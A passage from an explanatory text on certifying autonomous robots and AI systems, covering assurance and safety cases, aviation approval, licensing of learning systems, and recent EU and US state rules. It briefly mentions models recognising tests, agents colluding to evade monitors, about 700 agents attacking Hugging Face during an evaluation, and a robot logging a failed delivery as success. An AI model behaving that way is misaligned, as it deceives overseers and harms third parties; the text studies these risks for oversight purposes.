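|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is not ready, the robot keeps hold | Never arose | 53 of 53 | 100% |
| If the person is ready, the robot hands over the object | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
| The robot starts at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not in the model |
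| Within 10 cm of the person, the hand moves slower than 250 mm per second | 90 of 90 | Never arose | Not in the model |

The perfect simulation score in the second row comes from a badly written requirement. The simulator's check counted the person as ready only when the sensors registered them as ready, so sensor errors could never count against the robot. The two versions of the patient rule also differ in whether they refer to beliefs or to the actual state of the world. For the third row, one sentence in the paper gives 78 violations, but the paper's table and the rest of its text indicate 78 passes and 20 violations.

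When methods continue to disagree, Webster and colleagues suggest claiming only what all the results support. If three methods estimate a robot's reliability at 92%, 98% and 93%, they would claim a reliability of at least 92%. This is sensible, but 92% is not a guaranteed minimum, because all three estimates could be too high for the same reason. For example, eight of the ten volunteers had experience of robotics and all ten practised first, so neither the experiment nor the models corrected from it could show how BERT 2 would fare with a confused patient.

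Methods that corroborate each other must also be able to fail in different ways. Webster and colleagues warn that simulating and model checking the same formal model gives less confidence, because any mistake in the model affects both results. When two results agree, a certifier should check what the methods behind them share.

### Safety cases for general AI systems

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI models write safety cases, as the aviation and nuclear industries do. One type of argument it suggests is that a model is unable to cause a particular harm. It is easy to show that a robot with no arm can't open a drawer. For a general model, the evidence is that it failed when testers asked it to do something dangerous, but a reviewer can object that the testers asked badly or that the model recognised the test.

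Lee and colleagues explain why the established approach doesn't transfer easily. Aircraft engineers specify what a part should do before they build it, but developers discover many of a general model's abilities after training it. The company that uses the model may not control when its supplier updates it. There may also be no agreed right answers to test against, in which case whoever writes the assurance case argues that the system is no worse than what it replaces. The standard this sets depends on how good the old system was. If hospital porters injure two people a year with their trolleys, the robots that replace them could also injure two people a year and still meet it.

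To make AI safety cases easier to write and compare, Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and developed a method with three levels. A taxonomy classifies the claims, arguments and evidence. Templates specify how to assemble them, and patterns combine templates for four recurring problems:

- the developer discovers risks through testing
- the author can only compare the system with an existing one
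- the model keeps changing
- approval depends on whether a score passes a threshold.

For Robot A's language model, the pattern for changing models would link each claim to the model version its evidence came from, so that after an update an author can see which claims have lost their support. The method helps the author notice a missing piece, but it can't supply the evidence, and an argument can fill in the whole template and still be weak.

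Some proposals present the argument before the evidence exists. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI agent whose developer trains it to be honest through debate. The argument needs four claims: that the agent has become good at debating, that this skill implies it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. Tests could support the first claim. The second may face an undercutting defeater, since persuasive people aren't always honest. The paper lists the open research problems that would have to be solved before the argument became convincing.

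Anthropic, the developer of Claude, likewise described its 2024 examples as sketches rather than full safety cases. It estimated that a full case could run to hundreds of pages and considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. It proposed aiming instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Lee and colleagues come closer to a finished case by applying their method to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, though the example is illustrative. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also uses an illustrative case, to criticise current safety cases for frontier AI from the standpoint of established safety engineering.

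Developers have begun to adopt the idea of safety cases. In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The guidelines did not cover the use of finished models, but they recommended measures that could supply evidence for a case, such as keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and halting progress if a model recognises too often that it is being tested.

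OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. This process is internal. Outsiders would need to read the claims, the evidence and the unresolved defeaters to judge whether the arguments are sound.

### Objections to assurance cases

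Critics say an assurance case invites confirmation bias, because its author starts from the conclusion and looks for support. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

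Bloomfield and Rushby make the search for doubts part of the method. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes their use of counter-claims and counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. For the hospital, someone would write the best possible case that the robots will injure a patient within a year. This should work better if the writer doesn't report to the company selling the robots, since a team with an interest in the result can write a weak counter-case.

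It is also hard to show that assurance cases prevent accidents, because industries that use them tend to have inspectors, incident reporting and strict design rules too, any of which could explain a good safety record. The method's popularity doesn't show that it works either. Mirto and colleagues found that research on satisfying regulators relies mainly on assurance cases and regulatory analysis, but they counted papers without assessing their quality.

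A narrower benefit, helping reviewers find faults, would be easier to test. Researchers could plant known faults in the evidence for several systems, give some reviewers a structured case and others the same material as ordinary reports, and compare how many faults each group finds. Until there are good results of this kind, it is reasonable to require a case because it exposes the reasoning to criticism, but not to treat a system as safer just because it has one.

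Numerical confidence scores can also mislead. Suppose an assessor has 95% confidence in each of the robots' four claims. Multiplying these gives 81% for the whole case. If the author splits each claim in two and the assessor again assigns 95% to every part, the result falls to 66%, although nothing about the robots has changed. Averaging is worse because it can hide a serious weakness. Three claims at 99% and one at 20% average 79%, even if the claim at 20% is that the robot can detect people. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate such measures to make a case look more rigorous than it is.

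Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this criticism and argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. But some of the numbers in a case are measurements, and the certifier needs them. The scanner's error rate comes from counted tests, and anyone can repeat the calculation. This is not true of an assessor's 95% confidence that the hazard list is complete. The certifier can ask the author to report measured rates with their margins of error and to state judgements in words, with reasons that a reviewer can dispute.

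## Who certifies, and against what

Somebody with the authority to accept a finished assurance case must judge it against a standard. Fisher and colleagues distinguish regulations, the rules an authority sets, from standards, the documents that explain how to prove compliance and are usually written by panels of experts. They found that most existing standards contain little or nothing about autonomy, and that regulators never use many of them.

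An assessor can approve a system's design, license the system for what it has shown it can do, or audit the company that develops it.

| | Approval of a design | Licence based on performance | Audit of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | The design and the evidence that it meets a standard | What the system does, in tests and in use | The company's procedures and whether it follows them |
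| Who decides | A regulator, such as an aviation authority | The authority responsible for the place or activity | An auditor, whom the company usually pays |
| How long the decision lasts | Until the regulator withdraws it | Until the licence expires, or new evidence widens or narrows it | Until the next audit, often a year later |
| What a change triggers | Approval of the changed design | New tests for the affected tasks and conditions | Often nothing until the next audit |

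### Approving a design: aviation

Aviation regulators approve each aircraft design and the software in it. For the software, US and European regulators accept a standard called DO-178C. The developer first classifies each program by the worst effect its failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (none). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them, the person who checks the work can't be the one who did it.

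Many of the objectives concern traceability. The developer links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. The developer must remove or justify any code that doesn't trace to a requirement. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If Robot A enters the corridor only when it believes the corridor is clear and its battery is above 20%, this takes three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

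All of this assumes that people write the requirements before the code and that neither changes afterwards without review. A separate process for the whole aircraft checks whether the requirements are right. Software with the Warsaw Airbus's definition of "on the ground" could therefore meet every objective.

A BDI agent suits these rules fairly well, because a developer can trace each plan to a requirement. The rules don't suit a neural network such as Robot A's person detector, which may have millions of learned weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. As with a language-model agent, a few tests would cover all the ordinary code around the weights, so complete traceability and coverage would be no evidence that the network recognises a patient in a wheelchair.

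The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill this gap with what it calls learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the network will work, shows that the training and test data represent those conditions, controls the training process, and gives evidence that the network performs well on data it was not trained on. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems or networks that keep learning in service. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed proposals for rules on trustworthy AI. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, began work in 2019 on a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation and were still drafting it in 2025.

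So the European work is most advanced for components like the person detector, which has one fixed job. It mostly doesn't cover agents that choose their own goals. The developer of such an agent could still use the design route by confining the learned parts to perception and leaving the choices to a program that people can read.

Design approval can also cover interaction if every maker builds to the same standard. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two airliners get too close, their units exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Both units follow a common protocol, much like the corridor's turn-taking contract. Regulators have no comparable protocol for agents that negotiate in ordinary language.

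Approval of an aircraft design normally doesn't expire, but the manufacturer needs further approval to change the design. This arrangement is reasonable for equipment that changes every few years. For a network retrained every month, it would be practical only if the regulator approved some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices.

### Licensing a system for what it has shown it can do

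The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US Department of Defense, proposed a different model for systems that adapt or learn. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) compares it to a driving licence, which permits certain activities, such as driving a car but not a bus, in certain places. The authority grants the licence on a mixture of evidence, including the applicant's age, training, road test and record, without claiming to have proved beyond all doubt that the driver is safe.

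An autonomous system would similarly get a licence for stated missions, environments and ways of operating. The licence could start narrow and expand. In their example, a reconnaissance drone has trouble with high winds and tall obstacles. The authority first licenses it for light winds over flat ground, then for either stronger winds or obstacles but not both, and finally for general use. Robot A might first get a licence for daytime deliveries with Robot B switched off, then for either working at night or sharing the corridor, and later for sharing it at night.

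The evidence can include formal proofs, test results, the system's record in similar conditions, and even the developer's past projects. To judge the tests, Tate and colleagues propose "normative oracles". Each consists of a standard for good and bad behaviour, a method of comparing the system's behaviour with that standard, and a way of expressing the result. They compare these parts to an answer key, a grader and a score.

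An oracle's task is often easier than that of the system it checks. Choosing a good path over rough ground is hard, but a vehicle stuck in a ditch has clearly chosen a bad one. In the earlier example, Robot A took its load round the basement and back to the pharmacy, and its interpreter recorded a success, but an oracle that compared the place of delivery with the order would record a failure.

Developers sometimes build an oracle into the product as a monitor, and then need another oracle to judge the monitor. Tate and colleagues cite the Boeing 787 as a warning. Its developers turned a check for misaligned packets of transponder data into a routine that corrected them, but they set no standard for that routine and did not monitor it in testing. So they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

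Under this proposal, testing continues while the system is in use. Data from use can support a wider licence. If a system learns, the authority retests it at intervals or after particular events, and a monitor can trigger a recall if the system's decisions drift from the standard. If retesting justifies only a narrower licence, the operator may be able to restore the original version. If the requirements change during development, the developer has to alter the system and then rebuild the arguments that relied on the old design.

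Tate and colleagues expect many licensed "systems" to be teams of people and machines, so an authority could also license Robots A and B as a pair. In the companion volume, they add that monitors designed for one system would need adapting for a group, because its members could collude to avoid detection.

The proposal is a framework without a worked example. Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the available methods were not good enough to put learning systems into use. Among the missing pieces they named were ways to turn ordinary language into testable standards and ways to combine licences for parts into a licence for the whole. Researchers have since made progress on both, but neither problem is solved, because translating ordinary language into standards still produces errors and contracts are still difficult to combine.

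### Where the comparison with people fails

A British driving test involves about 40 minutes on the road. If a candidate's dangerous mistakes happened independently at a constant rate, 40 minutes without one would show with 95% confidence only that the candidate makes fewer than one every 13 minutes on average. That evidence alone would not be enough to license anyone, but examiners can rely on such a short test because they already know a lot about people. For example, a candidate who notices a cyclist in sunshine will also notice one in the shade.

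A machine may not share these abilities. A neural network can recognise standing patients almost perfectly but miss most of those lying on the floor, and an examiner could not infer the second fact from the first. The examiner has to find out which abilities go together in each system, and this may change when the developer retrains it. Machines also lack some human failings, such as fatigue, so a test copied from the human one includes unnecessary checks as well as leaving gaps.

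Robots also differ from people in that their software can be copied. A driving examiner's mistake puts one bad driver on the road, but a mistake in licensing a robot's software may let 10,000 robots operate with the same fault. Unlike the standard for human drivers, the standard of evidence for robots should therefore rise with the size of the fleet.

The licence also affects how people drive after the test. Drivers who take risks may be hurt, lose their licence or go to prison, and most want to avoid these outcomes. Withdrawing Robot A's licence stops the robot, but the threat of losing it gives the robot no reason to drive carefully unless the developer has somehow built one in. The threat puts pressure on the developer instead, so an authority that licenses machines needs penalties that matter to developers.

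In other ways a machine is easier to examine than a person. The examiner can repeat the same test thousands of times from the same starting point, read the logs and, for a BDI agent, read the plans. The experience of every copy can go into one record. Tate and colleagues use this kind of evidence, so their proposal depends less on the analogy than its name suggests. Human licensing is a good model for the form of the decision, a limited permission that the authority can extend or withdraw, but not for the short practical test.

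### Checking that users understand the system

People who work beside a robot need to predict what it will do. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, propose making this predictability part of verification and validation. The system should let people understand its goals, its intentions towards them, its awareness of the situation, the limits of what it can do, the basis of its analysis, and its role in the team. Designers, testers and users should share this understanding. Users then train with the system in a variety of scenarios, which also test whether it keeps to the principles programmed into it.

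A hospital could turn this into a measurable requirement. A tester describes a situation to a nurse, such as a patient sitting in the corridor while both lifts are out of service, and asks what Robot A will do. The tester then puts the robot in that situation. The proportion of correct predictions measures how well nurses understand the robot. The most useful scenarios are those in which the robot fails, because a nurse who expects it to detect a patient on the floor when it can't will rely on it too much.

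The results would support a claim about how people will use the robot, but they would not show that it is safe, because nurses could correctly predict that it will hit them. Language-model agents add a further difficulty because they can explain a decision clearly in a way that doesn't match how the model reached it. Asking nurses to predict actions avoids this problem, while asking whether they found the explanation convincing would make it worse.

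### What the laws assess

The EU AI Act is closest to the design route. It requires a conformity assessment of a "high-risk" AI system, for its intended purpose, before a company sells it. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the developer does the assessment itself. That is not certification as defined here, because no independent body decides. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment the product already needs. The Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law.

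An outside assessor's certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five years for a product, and can be renewed. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the developer specified the change in the original assessment. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

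California moved from certifying models towards auditing companies. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the bill's earlier versions. At first, the bill would have let private organisations certify AI models, and certification would have been a defence if someone sued the developer for injury. Legislators weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut, and then dropped it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a later version that would have created one set of standards for legal compliance and a higher set for safety.

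The governor signed the final version in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which defines an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. Under the previous definition, an audit assessed whether the AI system or model itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for recognising expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The law does not oblige any company to hire one. If an AI system harms somebody, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

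From January 2029, a companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires anyone selling or carrying out one of these audits to register with the state first. Auditors can't assess their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at that company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred them from working for the company for a year after the audit. The audit report, which goes to the company, must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and any important evidence or access that the auditor lacked.

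Both California laws let the audited company pay the auditor, and SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result. This falls short of NASA's financial independence, under which the developer does not control the budget. A company that dislikes a critical report can hire a different auditor next year, even if the fee never depended on the findings.

Illinois does require some large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that SB 315, signed in July 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models if the company earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest companies covered. Later violations can cost up to $3 million.

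Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes these as safety audits of models, whereas Latham & Watkins calls them compliance audits. The latter is more accurate because the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. Much of the Act concerns a safety framework that the developer writes for itself. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier version of the text, the framework covers subjects such as cybersecurity, incident response and the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. It also covers how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Developers must publish a transparency report before they release a new or substantially modified model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but they have a large say in which changes require one.

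Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The government has a separate framework for reviewing models, which companies also join voluntarily. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials discussed it with companies in August but kept it secret, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling". Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell what passing the review means. The government can still force models off the market, as it did in June when it used export controls against two Anthropic models,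 Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It then worked with the company to strengthen their security before making them available.

| Law or agreement | What it assesses | Who assesses it | Does it address interacting agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A system, for its intended purpose | The developer, or an outside body for some systems | Partly. A system must be resilient to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, but nobody assesses the group |
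| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A company's controls for a system or model | An auditor, if the company hires one | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | A company's compliance with the Act | An independent auditor, every year | Not specifically |
| White House accord | A company's internal controls | An external auditor | Not in its reported terms |
| Federal review framework | A model | The US government | Unknown, because the criteria are secret |

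None of these would require anyone to check that Robots A and B can share a corridor. The same gap affects much larger groups. The 700 or so agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face were running inside a company's own evaluation. Illinois requires a developer's framework to discuss this type of risk, but the developer could comply by describing how it controls each agent, without limiting what the agents could do together.

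### Evidence a certifier should refuse

Suppose the company that sells Robot A applies for design approval with complete traceability from requirements to code to tests. The certifier should accept this as evidence that the software implements the requirements, but not that the requirements are right. To show that, the company needs evidence such as a hazard analysis and trials with hospital staff. For the person detector, the certifier should reject a high accuracy score on images that the company chose, unless the company can show that the images represent this hospital's patients, lighting and equipment. The company's declaration that it assessed its own system under the EU AI Act would still need checking.

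If the company applies for a licence instead, the certifier needs enough runs to support the claimed failure rate, with separate tests for rare situations such as fire alarms. One faultless demonstration is not enough, even on a difficult route. The certifier should also reject records from an earlier version, a different hospital, or Robot A working without Robot B. Staff satisfaction surveys cannot replace these tests, because people can be happy with a robot that has not yet encountered a patient on the floor.

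The weakest application would rely on an audit of the company that supplies the robot's language model. A clean report under the Illinois law could show that the supplier substantially followed its own framework, which might never mention robots. The hospital's certifier should ask for the full report, read its list of what the auditor did not assess, and require direct evidence for each item that the robots' safety depends on. If the auditor examined how the supplier approves new models, but not how this model handles a driving command, the report contains no evidence about how the robots will behave in the corridor.
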